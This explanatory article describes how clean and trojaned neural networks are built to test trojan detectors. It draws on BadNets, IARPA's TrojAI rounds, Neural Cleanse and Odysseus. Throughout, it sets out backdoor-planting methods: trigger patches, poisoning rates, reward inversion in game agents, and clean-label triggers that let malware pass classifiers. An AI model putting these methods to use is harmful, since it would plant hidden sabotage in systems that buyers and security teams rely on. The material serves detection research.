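# Building sets of clean and trojaned neural networks to test trojan detectors

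## What is a reference population, and why does a detector need one?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Engineers mostly cannot tell from the weights how the network will respond to a new input, so sabotage can go unnoticed. Someone who controls the training can add a hidden behaviour, called a trojan or backdoor, that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The network works normally on all other inputs.

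A trojan detector is a method for finding out whether a network contains such a behaviour. To test one, researchers need networks whose status they already know. They don't know the status of a network from a stranger, so they make their own. They train hundreds or thousands of networks, putting trojans into some and leaving the rest clean. A set of networks of known status, built to develop or test detectors, is called a reference population. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020. It produced 19,264 such networks, about half of them trojaned, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

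### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They trained an ordinary network on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, and it reached an average accuracy of 90.0%. Then they copied some of the stop-sign training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and changed the labels from "stop" to "speed limit". They trained the same architecture again with the altered copies added to the training set.

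The new network reached 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, so it looked about as good as the clean one. But it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) uses the same case to explain what TrojAI is for.

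In this network, the yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the answer the attacker wants. The trojan is the learned behaviour that connects the trigger to the target label. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, here 90.3%. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without a trigger, here 89.3%.

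The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry both the trigger and the attacker's label. Suppose a trainer starts with the 8,612 images and adds 861 stamped copies. The training set grows to 9,473 and the poisoning rate is 9.1%. (Measured against the original set it would be 10%, and Gu and colleagues define their own proportion that way, so figures from different papers do not always line up.)

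An attacker needs both a high ASR and high clean accuracy, because a buyer would reject a network that often misreads ordinary signs. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the trigger also has to be rare in normal use, or the fault would show up by accident. The trigger need not be an artificial mark. In IARPA's example, a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

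In the traffic-sign results, average clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. These changes might look suspicious to someone who could compare the trojaned network with the clean one, but a buyer doesn't have the clean one.

### What the buyer can see

A threat model describes what the attacker can do and what the defender has to work with. In one scenario that Gu and colleagues set out, a user sends a description of a network's architecture to an outside trainer, who returns the weights. The user accepts the network if its accuracy is high enough on images the trainer has never seen. The trainer may add images to the training set, change settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), or set the weights directly. In another scenario,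 the user downloads a trained network from a public repository and adapts it.

The accuracy check cannot catch the trojan in either scenario, because none of the user's test images has a yellow square on it. The user also cannot look through the training data for odd stop signs. Reese and colleagues say TrojAI concentrated on finished networks for this reason, since organisations that acquire models from vendors or repositories often can see little or none of the training data. They have to decide whether to trust a network using only the network itself and perhaps a small set of clean images.

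*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three levels of trojan detection. Dataset-level detection searches the training set for poisoned examples, but this buyer does not have the training set. Input-level detection checks whether each input would set off a trojan, so it can catch an attack only once an input containing the trigger arrives. Model-level detection judges the network as a whole, and it is the only one the buyer can use to find out before deployment whether the network is trojaned.

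A model-level detector produces one score per network, so each network counts as one test of the detector. Running the yellow-square network on ten thousand photographs doesn't add more tests. A detector that catches it has one success, which is roughly as informative as one recovered patient in a drug trial. A researcher needs many clean networks to estimate how often the detector raises a false alarm, and many trojaned ones to estimate how often it misses a trojan. Each has to come from its own training run, or at least differ enough from the others to count as a separate data point. Building these populations therefore takes a lot of computation and storage. The weights of the TrojAI networks alone take up about 3.3 terabytes.

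### What detectors do with reference models

Detectors fall into three broad families, and they depend on reference models to very different degrees.

Weight analysis examines a network's parameters without running it on any input. A typical version, which Reese and colleagues describe, reduces each network to a list of summary numbers: the smallest and largest weight in each layer, the mean, various measures of overall size, and the singular values of the weight matrices. It then trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, on these lists, each labeled "clean" or "trojaned". The classifier learns only from this reference population, and it learns whatever numerical pattern separates the two groups, without any model of what a trigger is. Some other weight methods start from a theory. A team at the University of California San Diego reasoned that a class which must accept any input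 with a trigger on it will accumulate unusually large positive weights in the network's last layer, so they test whether one class stands out. Reference networks can refine that method by supplying the threshold, since the normal spread of last-layer weights varies between architectures.

Meta-classifiers in the narrower sense judge a network by its behaviour. Xu and colleagues train a set of small "shadow models", some benign and some trojaned, on the same task as the suspect network. They feed each model the same ten queries and train a classifier to tell benign models from trojaned ones by their outputs. They tune the queries at the same time to make the outputs as informative as possible. Because the defender doesn't know which attack was used, they draw the shadow models' trojans from a wide distribution of possible attacks, a technique they call jumbo learning. They also tried training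 on benign models only and flagging anything that looked different. This sometimes worked well and sometimes failed, so trojaned examples seem worth making. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019) describes a similar method that uses hundreds of clean and poisoned networks per dataset, with a small set of optimised test images in place of the queries.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, take each label $y_t$ in turn and search for the smallest patch that turns clean images $x$ into that label. The patch consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 fix how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The search minimises

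$$\ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

where $f$ is the network, $\ell$ measures how far its answer is from $y_t$, $|m|$ is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. For most labels the patch has to be large. For a trojan's target label it can be about as small as the attacker's own trigger: on handwritten digits, where the attacker's square covered 16 pixels, the search found a mask of size 12. The method then computes an anomaly index for each label, which is the distance of its mask size from the median over all labels, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. An unusually small mask with an index above 2 marks the label as infected.

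The method compares the labels within a single network with one another and needs no training on other models. It does need other models to test whether it works. Wang and colleagues ran it on six infected networks and their clean counterparts. Every infected network had an index above 3 and every clean one stayed below 2, but the sample was very small. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a case where the same method built a near-perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the reconstructed patch looked like an actual aeroplane, so the network answered "airplane". Finding out how often this happens requires a set of clean networks.

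The families overlap. TopoTrigger, one of the TrojAI inversion methods, reconstructs several candidate triggers and then feeds their shapes and colours into a classifier trained on reference models. Reese and colleagues report that its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of reference models.

### Scoring a detector

The usual measure of success is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Take six models, three of each kind, ranked by a detector's suspicion score:

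| Suspicion score | True status |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | trojaned |
| 0.80 | trojaned |
| 0.70 | clean |
| 0.55 | trojaned |
| 0.30 | clean |
| 0.10 | clean |

There are nine ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one. The detector scores the trojaned model higher in eight of these pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. In the other pair, the clean model scores 0.70 and the trojaned model scores 0.55. A perfect ranking would give an AUC of 1, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

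AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would leave it unchanged. TrojAI at first ranked its competitors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Reese and colleagues recount that teams then spent a good deal of their time adjusting their probabilities, which did nothing to improve their detectors. The programme switched to AUC. However, AUC doesn't set a threshold, and a buyer needs one. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the table flags all three trojaned models and one clean model. At 0.75, it flags no clean models but misses one trojaned model.

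Published AUCs are often high. Xu and colleagues report an average of 97%, and a weight-analysis method from the International Computer Science Institute scored between 0.72 and 0.99 on seven TrojAI rounds. But AUC measures only whether a detector tends to score trojaned models higher than clean ones. It would be the same if the detector ranked them that way for a reason unrelated to the trojan.

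### The evaluator makes both classes

In a reference population, the same people produce the clean and trojaned models, but they cannot produce both in exactly the same way. At least the training data differ, and usually other things do too. When Gu and colleagues put trojans into digit classifiers, training did not always converge, and in some cases they had to change the step size and batch size. This did no harm because they were demonstrating an attack. In a population built to test detectors, the same changes would give some trojaned models a training history that no clean model shares.

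Accuracy is a more familiar example. Wang and colleagues list clean accuracy for infected and clean versions of four classifiers, and the infected version is less accurate in every case, by between 0.32 and 2.62 percentage points. Ranking all eight networks together by error rate alone gives an AUC of 0.75, halfway between chance and perfect detection, without any search for a trigger. Eight networks prove very little, and Wang and colleagues' own detector does not use accuracy. Reese and colleagues call error rate and overall accuracy "significant confounders" and say that false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, often because detectors were responding to ordinary misclassification.

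A loss of accuracy may be a side effect of the trojan, in which case a detector that relies on it is using a real clue. The clue is a poor one, because an attacker can remove the loss with further training, and careless training of a clean network will produce the same loss. Other differences, called pipeline artifacts, come from how the models were made and not from the backdoor. For example, an evaluator might train every clean sign classifier at one learning rate and every trojaned one at another, because training on the poisoned data would not converge otherwise. Weight analysis and meta-classifiers are the most exposed to pipeline artifacts, since they learn whatever separates the labels. Trigger inversion is less exposed because its criterion is fixed in advance, at least until somebody tunes its threshold on the same population. If the learning rate leaves a detectable trace in the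 weights, a classifier could reach an AUC of 1 on the evaluator's models and still do no better than chance on a network that a buyer brings in from somewhere else.

Collecting the clean models from outside does not help, because every clean network would then come from someone else and every trojaned one from the evaluator's own machines. The detector could tell the two groups apart even more easily by their source.

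## How is a population generated, step by step?

An evaluator writes down the settings for each network, and software trains a model from each list of settings. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) presents an open-source set of Python tools for this from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Earlier demonstrations of trojan attacks had each used their own triggers and training procedures, which made them hard to reproduce, and nobody knew whether a detector that worked on one kind of trojan would work on another.

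The framework describes a population as a triple $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{M})$. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ holds the clean examples and their triggered versions. The experiment $\mathcal{E}$ specifies which of those examples a model is given and the label of each. $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of trained models.

### Drawing the settings

TrojAI's second image round, from August 2020, provides an example of a list of settings. Its networks recognise invented traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the programme's tests and documented each round, gives the range for every setting in *image-classification-aug2020*.

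The table below shows an example configuration that fits those ranges. It does not describe a particular model in the set. The last four rows use the default training settings in TrojAI's software reference.

| Setting | Value for this model | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Status | trojaned | clean or trojaned, half each |
| Architecture | ResNet-50 | more than 20 standard image networks |
| Number of sign classes | 12 | 10 ± 5 or 20 ± 5 |
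| Trigger type | polygon with 7 sides | polygon with 3 to 12 sides, or a photo filter |
| Trigger colour | red 212, green 40, blue 95 | random |
| Trigger size | 9% of the image area | 2% to 25% |
| Attacked classes | one (class 4) | one, two or all |
| Target label | class 9 | any class |
| Trigger fraction | 24% | 1% to 50% |
| Background photographs | Cityscapes | five sets of road scenes |
| Sign size | 46% of the background | 20% to 80% |
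| Rain | none | none in half of cases, otherwise random |
| Fog | 6% | none in half of cases, otherwise random |
| Training algorithm | Adam, learning rate 0.0001 | framework default |
| Batch size (examples per weight update) | 32 | framework default |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 10 | framework default |
| Data set aside to monitor training | 5% | framework default |

A clean model needs the same list without the trigger rows.

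NIST deliberately controlled some of these values, namely the number of classes, the trigger type and the number of attacked classes, because it wanted to know whether they made trojans harder to detect. For the number of classes, it used what it calls "blocking with randomness". It first assigned each model to a block, such as "about 10 classes", and then drew the exact number at random from that block's range, in this case 5 to 15. The blocks ensure that there are enough models at both ends of the overall range to compare, and the random draw varies the number within each block.

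Two class-number blocks, two trigger types and three options for the attacked classes make 12 combinations. Half of the 1,104 models in the public training set were trojaned, so an even spread would put 46 trojaned models in each combination.

In the first round, two months earlier, the controlled settings were architecture, trigger size and trigger fraction. Trigger size was about 6% or 20% of the sign, give or take 4 percentage points, and trigger fraction was about 10% or 50%, give or take 5. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* plots detection error against each of the three settings and finds no clear pattern.

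NIST recorded the other model-level settings but did not control them. In the second round, these included the architecture, the background photographs and the weather. Random draws balance such settings between clean and trojaned models only on average. With 22 architectures and 1,104 models, each architecture would have about 50 models. If NIST drew architectures without regard to whether a model was trojaned, four or five of the 22 would have a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 by chance. A detector could gain a little from learning which architectures had more trojaned models, but that advantage would disappear on a newly drawn set of models.

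Some of the variation is among the images used to train a single model. The software rotates each sign by up to 30 degrees, changes its size by up to 10%, shifts it, adds noise and changes the viewing angle. Every model, clean or trojaned, is trained on images with these changes, because any competent sign classifier has to cope with them.

As a design gains settings, the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of models anyone can train. A TrojAI round from March 2021 used networks that judge whether a product or film review is positive. NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* lists three language models to supply the input, two classifier types, three dropout rates, three trigger lengths, two ways of arranging triggers, three trigger fractions, three kinds of condition on when the trigger works, and three options for adversarial training. Dropout switches off random parts of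 a network during training, and adversarial training trains a network on deliberately difficult inputs. These settings give 2,916 combinations, but the training set has only 1,656 models. Most combinations therefore have one model or none, so the set supports conclusions about single settings much better than conclusions about how settings interact.

### Building the clean and triggered data

The framework makes the clean dataset first and then modifies copies of it. TrojAI's *Getting Started* manual describes four building blocks. An Entity is a piece of data, such as a sign, a background photograph or a trigger. A Transform changes one Entity, for example by rotating or recolouring it. A Merge combines two Entities into one. A Pipeline runs Transforms and Merges in sequence.

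For the model in the table, one Pipeline takes a sign, transforms it and merges it into a Cityscapes photograph. Another Pipeline makes a triggered copy by also merging a seven-sided polygon onto the sign. The clean image and its triggered copy have the same filename in different folders, so the software can find the original and its true label.

The experiment then decides which copies to use. It consists of three tables, one for training, one for testing without triggers and one for testing with them. All three have the same columns. A few rows of the training table might look like this:

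| File | True label | Training label | Triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean/sign_0001 | 4 | 4 | no |
| polygon/sign_0002 | 4 | 9 | yes |
| clean/sign_0003 | 7 | 7 | no |

The second row inserts the trojan. Its image shows a class 4 sign with the polygon on it, but its training label is 9, so the network is trained to answer 9. Keeping the true label beside the training label lets anyone check later what the attacker changed.

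In TrojAI's source code for this step, a triggered image replaces its clean original. Gu and colleagues instead kept the originals and added triggered copies in the traffic-sign attack described earlier. Replacement keeps the training set the same size, which removes one difference between clean and trojaned models. If an evaluator sets the trigger fraction to zero, the same code produces a table with no triggered images, so the evaluator can use the same software for both kinds of model.

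The trigger fraction differs from the poisoning rate when an evaluator attacks only some classes, because the code calculates the fraction within those classes. Suppose the example model has 12,000 training images, 1,000 for each class. A trigger fraction of 24% then means 240 triggered images, all from class 4. The poisoning rate is 240 out of 12,000, or 2%. If the evaluator attacked all 12 classes with the same setting, the poisoning rate would be 24%.

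Some networks learn from rewards rather than labelled examples, so the trainer has to change the reward instead of the label. Karra and colleagues did this to an agent playing a boxing video game. Their trigger added 100 to every number the agent observed, wrapping round to zero at 256, and they reversed the sign of the reward whenever the trigger was present. The agent trained on ten copies of the game at once, eight clean and two poisoned. It scored an average of 52.22 over 100 games without the trigger and −62.69 over 100 games with it.

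### Training and measuring the model

The software now creates an untrained network of the chosen architecture and trains it on the rows of the training table. The framework's Runner component does this for one configuration and can train several models from it. The ModelGenerator component distributes the work over a computing cluster. Models trained from scratch each start from different random weights, so even two with identical settings end up with different weights.

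After training, the framework measures accuracy on three subsets of the test data. The full set of clean images gives the clean accuracy, and the triggered images give the attack success rate.

The remaining subset contains only clean images from the attacked classes, so it can show a loss of accuracy that is hard to see in the overall figure. If the example model's accuracy on clean class 4 signs fell from 99% to 87%, its overall accuracy across 12 equally common classes would fall by just one percentage point.

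The evaluator accepts the model if these figures pass preset thresholds. NIST asked for more than 99% accuracy in the second image round. In the review round, it asked for at least 80% accuracy on ordinary text and at least 95% on triggered text.

### Storing the model

Each accepted model gets its own folder. In the second image round, the folder holds the weights, the full configuration, the sign images, some example photographs, the training statistics for every epoch, and a file with a single number marking the model as clean or trojaned. A dataset-wide table lists every model's settings. The review round added the training log and the name of the computer that trained the model.

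A researcher needs these records to find pipeline artifacts. If the trojaned models differ from the clean ones because they trained for more epochs or on different machines, the researcher can find that cause in the records, but probably not from the weights alone.

Some of the files would also reveal whether a model is trojaned, so the detector must not have access to them during a test. Only models with a polygon trigger have an image of the polygon in their folders, and in the review round only trojaned models have a folder of poisoned examples.

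Mistakes can enter at this stage or just before it. In the first image round, a software bug left four models in the training set and two in the test set marked as poisoned although they contained no trigger. In the review round, a packaging error gave triggers to models that were supposed to be clean. NIST's list of affected models includes more than 150 from the training set, and NIST advises researchers to use the following round's data instead.

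### An early experiment with 2,160 digit classifiers

Karra and colleagues tested their framework on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to find out which settings affect whether a model learns a trojan. They used the same attack in every model, which was meant to make the model classify a 4 with the trigger on it as a 5.

The training runs varied in five ways. The share of poisoned data was 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50%. The trigger was either a small shape like a backwards Greek lambda or a rectangle of random pixels resembling a QR code. Its position was fixed or random, and it was upright or rotated. The batch size was 16, 32 or 64. Training 15 models for each of the 144 combinations produced 2,160 models, and those with at least 95% accuracy on both clean and triggered images were kept.

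The trigger's placement had the clearest effect. When the lambda stayed in one place, at least 11 of the 15 models passed in every combination. When it moved around, the results depended heavily on the amount of poisoning. With an upright lambda, 13 or 14 of 15 models passed at 5% poisoning, but only 2 of 15 passed at 50%, whatever the batch size. A plausible explanation for this surprising drop is that a network trained on many 4s labelled as 5s, and which has trouble locating the trigger that distinguishes them, starts to misclassify ordinary 4s.

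Rotation did not visibly change the number of models that passed. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 64 lengthened the average training run from 14.1 to 17.9 epochs, with similar attack success.

The 95% filter changes the composition of the population. If the design calls for equal numbers of fixed and moving triggers, the finished set will have many more fixed ones, unless the evaluator keeps training until each combination has its planned number of models.

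Karra and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method described earlier, on the models that passed. It flagged about 18% of them. On average, it flagged 19.6% of models with fixed triggers and 14.1% of those with moving ones. By trigger shape, the averages were 20.6% for the lambda and 13.2% for the random rectangle. Some of the combinations behind these averages contained only two models, so small differences between them mean little.

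The 18% detection rate is well below what Wang and colleagues reported for Neural Cleanse, their own method, which caught all six of their infected networks. But all 2,160 models were trojaned, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. If Neural Cleanse would also have flagged 18% of clean digit classifiers, its verdicts did not help tell trojaned models from clean ones. The experiment is much more useful as an early study of how networks learn trojans than as a test of a detector.

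### The TrojAI programme

IARPA's programme included clean and trojaned models in roughly equal numbers. IARPA invited proposals in May 2019. The main research contractors were ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. NIST, the Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories handled testing and evaluation.

The programme ran as a series of rounds, each with its own population, intended to become harder over time. After a practice round, NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 of them, from June 2020 to December 2024. They break down by domain as follows:

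| Domain | Period | Rounds | Models | Size (GB) | Public training models per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2020–2024 | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042.3 | 287–1,104 |
| Text tasks | 2021–2023 | 6 | 6,882 | 1,087.5 | 48–1,656 |
| Object detection | 2022–2023 | 2 | 918 | 207.6 | 121–144 |
| Cybersecurity | 2022–2024 | 6 | 2,568 | 44.5 | 48–384 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2023–2024 | 4 | 1,912 | 61.2 | 48–238 |
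| Large language models | 2024 | 3 | 194 | 815.4 | 2–12 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **19,264** | **3,258.6** | |

Two of these rounds, one for images and one for language models, asked teams to remove trojans and not to detect them.

The programme started with images because researchers had already studied attacks on image classifiers in depth. The text rounds covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, finding names and answering questions about a passage. The cybersecurity networks detected malware in PDF files, Android apps and network traffic, and some had only a few layers. The largest language models had 9 billion parameters.

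Model size limits how many networks an evaluator can store. Language models make up 1% of the TrojAI networks but take up 25% of the storage. They average about 4.2 GB each, compared with about 13 MB for the review classifiers of March 2021.

### Training, test and holdout sets

For most detection rounds, the evaluation team divided the models into three sets. It publicly released the training set with the correct answers, and teams used it to develop their detectors. It kept the test set on NIST's own machines. It also kept a holdout set private to check the test results.

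Teams never received the test models. They packaged a detector with all its software in a single file, called a container, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the container on a virtual machine without network access and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could use a separate server with a handful of training models to check that their software worked before submitting it for a full run.

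The programme wanted automatic detectors, so it ran the containers centrally. Sending out the test models would have been simpler, but researchers could then have examined each network by hand. Running the containers centrally also matched the situation of a buyer who receives a network and has to check it with a tool.

The holdout set was included because teams could submit about every 12 hours. Even without seeing the test models, a team can make small changes to its detector and keep those that raise the score, but some of the improvement will be luck. For example, on a test set of 50 clean and 50 trojaned models, a detector that guesses at random will have an average AUC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A team that submitted 60 unrelated random detectors over a month could expect the best of them to score about 0.63. On a holdout set that nobody had tuned against, the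 same detector would probably score about 0.5.

In the first round, the evaluators took every container that had reached a cross-entropy below 0.3465 on the test set and ran it on the holdout set. This threshold is half of 0.693, the cross-entropy of a detector that always answers "50% likely to be trojaned". *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) reported that the team IceTorch had the best holdout result, with a cross-entropy of 0.225 and an AUC of 0.97, so its detector was not simply overfitted to the test models. Later the programme left its rounds open to new submissions, and the evaluators ran containers on the holdout set when they saw a reason to.

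However, a holdout set cannot rule out every kind of false success. In the review round, NIST drew the test models from "an identical generating distribution" to the training models, using the same code, ranges and training procedure for both. If that pipeline left an artifact in the trojaned models, the artifact would appear in the training set, the test set and any holdout set made the same way, and a detector that had learned it would do well on all three.

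The size of the public training set affects how easily a detector can learn such things. The first four image rounds each had between 1,000 and 1,104 training models, and the March 2021 review round had 1,656. The next review round, a month later, had 48 training models and 480 test models. One language-model detection round had 11 training models and 136 test models, and for some later rounds the team released just one clean and one trojaned network.

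The evaluation team made these cuts because it wanted detectors that would work on unfamiliar networks after a small adjustment. An organisation checking a purchased model is unlikely to own a thousand labelled models of the same kind. One example of each type can be used to adjust a detector's threshold to a new architecture, but the detector must already be able to recognise trojans. For language models, storage was another reason. At their average size, a training set as large as that of March 2021 would have taken up about 7,000 GB, more than twice as much as all the TrojAI models together.

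## How are triggers and hidden behaviours varied?

Evaluators vary both the trigger and its effect. If every trojaned network in a population classified a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign, a detector could pass the test by recognising that one behaviour, but an attacker could choose many others. The TrojAI rounds contain examples of most kinds of trigger and effect.

### What activates the trojan

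A trigger can be a patch that changes a small area of the image, such as TrojAI's coloured polygons, or a filter that changes the whole image, for example by giving it a sepia tone. Filters are a problem for trigger inversion methods like Neural Cleanse, which search for an unusually small mask, because a sepia filter's mask covers the whole image. In later rounds the TrojAI team also gave its polygons a texture, which made them harder to reconstruct.

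A trigger patch can be placed at a fixed or random position. Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) preferred random positions in *Odyssey* because a network trained with the trigger always on the same pixels may learn its location rather than its pattern. Random placement also suits physical attacks, since an attacker cannot control exactly which pixels a sticker will occupy in a future photograph.

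A universal trigger works on images of every class, while a class-conditional trigger works only on certain source classes. To train networks with class-conditional triggers, the TrojAI team also put the trigger on images from other classes and left their labels correct. Otherwise, a network meant to misclassify only class 4 signs with a polygon as class 9 might learn to classify any sign with a polygon as class 9.

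Class-conditional triggers take much longer to search for than universal ones. For a German traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, a search for universal triggers has to try 43 target labels, while a search that allows for any single source class has to try 43 × 42 = 1,806 source-target pairs. *Universal Litmus Patterns* used a pairwise search as a baseline, and it took about 30 minutes per traffic-sign network. The paper's own method, which only feeds a few optimised images through the network, took about 20 milliseconds.

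TrojAI added spatial and spectral conditions. With a spatial condition, the trigger works only in a certain place, such as the lower left of a sign. With a spectral condition, it works only in a certain colour, so that a red polygon causes the error but a blue one of the same shape does not. A detector that reconstructs the right shape but tests it in the wrong place or colour will get normal output from the network.

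### Which answer the network gives

The attacker also chooses a label mapping, which sets the wrong label for each class. The table shows what a trojaned digit classifier might output when the trigger is on a 2, 5, 7 or 9.

| Mapping | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Many-to-one | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Many-to-many | 3 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

In the one-to-one case, only the label of the 2 changes. In the many-to-many case, each digit has its own target, which here is the next digit up. Edraki and colleagues introduced the mixed case, which combines shared and separate targets and leaves some triggered images with their correct labels.

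Many-to-many trojans are harder to train, because the network has to recognise the digit and the trigger together. Xu and colleagues could not get them to work reliably on spoken commands or film reviews and left those tasks out of that test. Edraki and colleagues found that a larger trigger patch raised the success rate of many-to-one attacks, probably because it gave the network a more prominent feature to learn. But it lowered the success rate of many-to-many and mixed attacks, where a large patch hides more of the object that determines the answer.

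One network can also contain several trojans, and TrojAI used up to four. One trigger might turn class 2 into class 3 while another turns class 5 into class 1. Two triggers can share a source class if the network can distinguish them. For example, a red polygon could turn class 2 into class 3 and a blue one could turn it into class 4. TrojAI could have used more than four triggers, but adding triggers risks more ordinary misclassification and therefore more false alarms.

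### Object detectors

An object detector draws a labelled box around each object in a picture, so a trigger can change a label, delete a box, add a false one or move an existing one. In one TrojAI example, a patch on a zebra makes the network miss that zebra but still find the others in the photograph.

A local trigger affects only the object that carries it, while a global trigger affects every box of a given class, and the attacker can put it in the background. Some triggers could pass as part of the scene. In one aerial photograph, the TrojAI team placed a trigger on a roundabout, where it might look like public art, and the network put a box in the wrong place.

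### Agents that learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a trojan can change a whole course of action. TrojAI's LavaWorld is a grid with a line of lava across the middle and one safe crossing. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner. Its reward at step $t$ of a game with at most $T$ steps is

$$R(s_t)=\begin{cases}1-0.9\,\dfrac{t}{T} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is the goal}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

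where $s_t$ is the agent's state. In a 100-step game, an agent that reaches the goal at step 20 earns 0.82. Lava kills the agent and earns nothing.

The agent observes only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it, which the game encodes as whole numbers from 0 to 10. The trigger multiplies all of these numbers by one constant and adds another, so that the agent receives values the game would never produce by itself. The TrojAI team wrote the altered reward as

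$$\bar R(s_t)=\begin{cases}1-R(s_t) & \text{if the trigger is present and } R(s_t)>0\\ R(s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Taken literally, this formula would not create the intended trojan. $R$ is zero on lava, so entering lava would still earn nothing, while reaching the goal at step 20 would earn 0.18. In words, the team describes a different rule, under which an agent that sees the trigger earns a positive, time-discounted reward for entering lava and zero for everything else. This matches how the finished agents behaved, as they went to the goal in normal games and into the lava when the trigger was present.

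An attacker has to interfere with the signal between the agent's sensor and its network to use this trigger. The team built a second version, Randomized LavaWorld, in which the trigger is part of the environment. Lava squares appear at random, and five in the shape of a cross activate the trojan. Once the agent observes the cross, the altered reward applies until the game ends, and only the lava squares in the cross earn it.

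The cross is called an in-distribution trigger because it can occur in an ordinary game, although it rarely does. An attacker needs to change only the reward. However, training would be very slow if crosses appeared only by chance, so the software can generate games that always contain one. Trojaned agents may then see far more crosses than clean agents, unless the evaluator trains the clean agents on the same games with the normal reward.

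Another environment, Colorful Memory, separates the trigger from its effect in time. The agent passes a pattern of coloured walls and later must choose between two corridors, when it can no longer observe the pattern. The trojan works only if the agent remembers the pattern. In a simulated driving task, the trigger is the way other objects move. When they flank or follow the vehicle, it heads for an obstacle it would normally avoid.

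### Malware classifiers

TrojAI's malware rounds used clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned training example keeps its true label. The networks in the PDF round classify a file from 135 measurements, such as its page count and number of JavaScript objects. The team first trained a clean network and ranked the measurements with SHAP, a method for estimating how much each input contributes to a network's output. To make a trigger, it then set 3 to 30 of the highest-ranked measurements to values that were either very common or very rare in the data.

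The team inserted this trigger only into harmless files and left them labelled as harmless, so checking the training labels would reveal no errors. The network learns to associate the trigger's values with harmless files, and an attacker can later give a malicious file the same values to get it past the classifier.

A trigger for a real file must also leave the file usable. For PDFs, the team kept only altered examples whose measurements could belong to a valid document. In Android apps, it changed only the hardware and permission entries in the app's manifest. In network traffic, it changed only each packet's payload, because altering the header could make the packet invalid.

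The method for choosing the features can greatly affect detection. While preparing the Android round, the team tried several existing detectors. The best one, which used the network's gradients, reached an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on trojans from one selection method, called Combined Greedy. The detector would have looked considerably better on a population without those trojans.

### Three early populations

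No evaluator can include every combination of these options, and three early projects sampled them in different ways. Edraki and colleagues used a wide catalogue of triggers and mappings. *Universal Litmus Patterns* used a small catalogue and kept half of it for testing. Xu and colleagues drew a new trigger at random for each model.

| | Odysseus | Litmus-pattern models | Jumbo learning (images) |
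|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger patterns | 47, plus colour filters | 20 | random for each model |
| Trigger size | mostly 1–3% of the image | 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels | 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, or the whole image |
| Position of patches | random | random corner, or anywhere | random |
| Label mapping | many-to-one, many-to-many, mixed | one-to-one | many-to-one |
| Poisoned images | 15–20% of the training set | half as many as clean images by default | 5–50% of the original set |

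#### Odysseus

Odysseus, Edraki and colleagues' dataset, has 3,460 models, about half of them clean. More than a thousand were trained on each of three collections of small images: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and Fashion-MNIST clothing. They chose a poisoning rate of 15–20% because models did badly on clean images at rates such as 50% and often failed to learn the trojan at rates below 10%. They rejected trojaned models whose accuracy on clean images was not close to that of clean models, giving a difference of 2% as an example.

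Their estimates of each network's average margin give a good reason to vary the mapping. The margin is roughly how far an image has to change before the network's answer changes.

| Training images | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.060 | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
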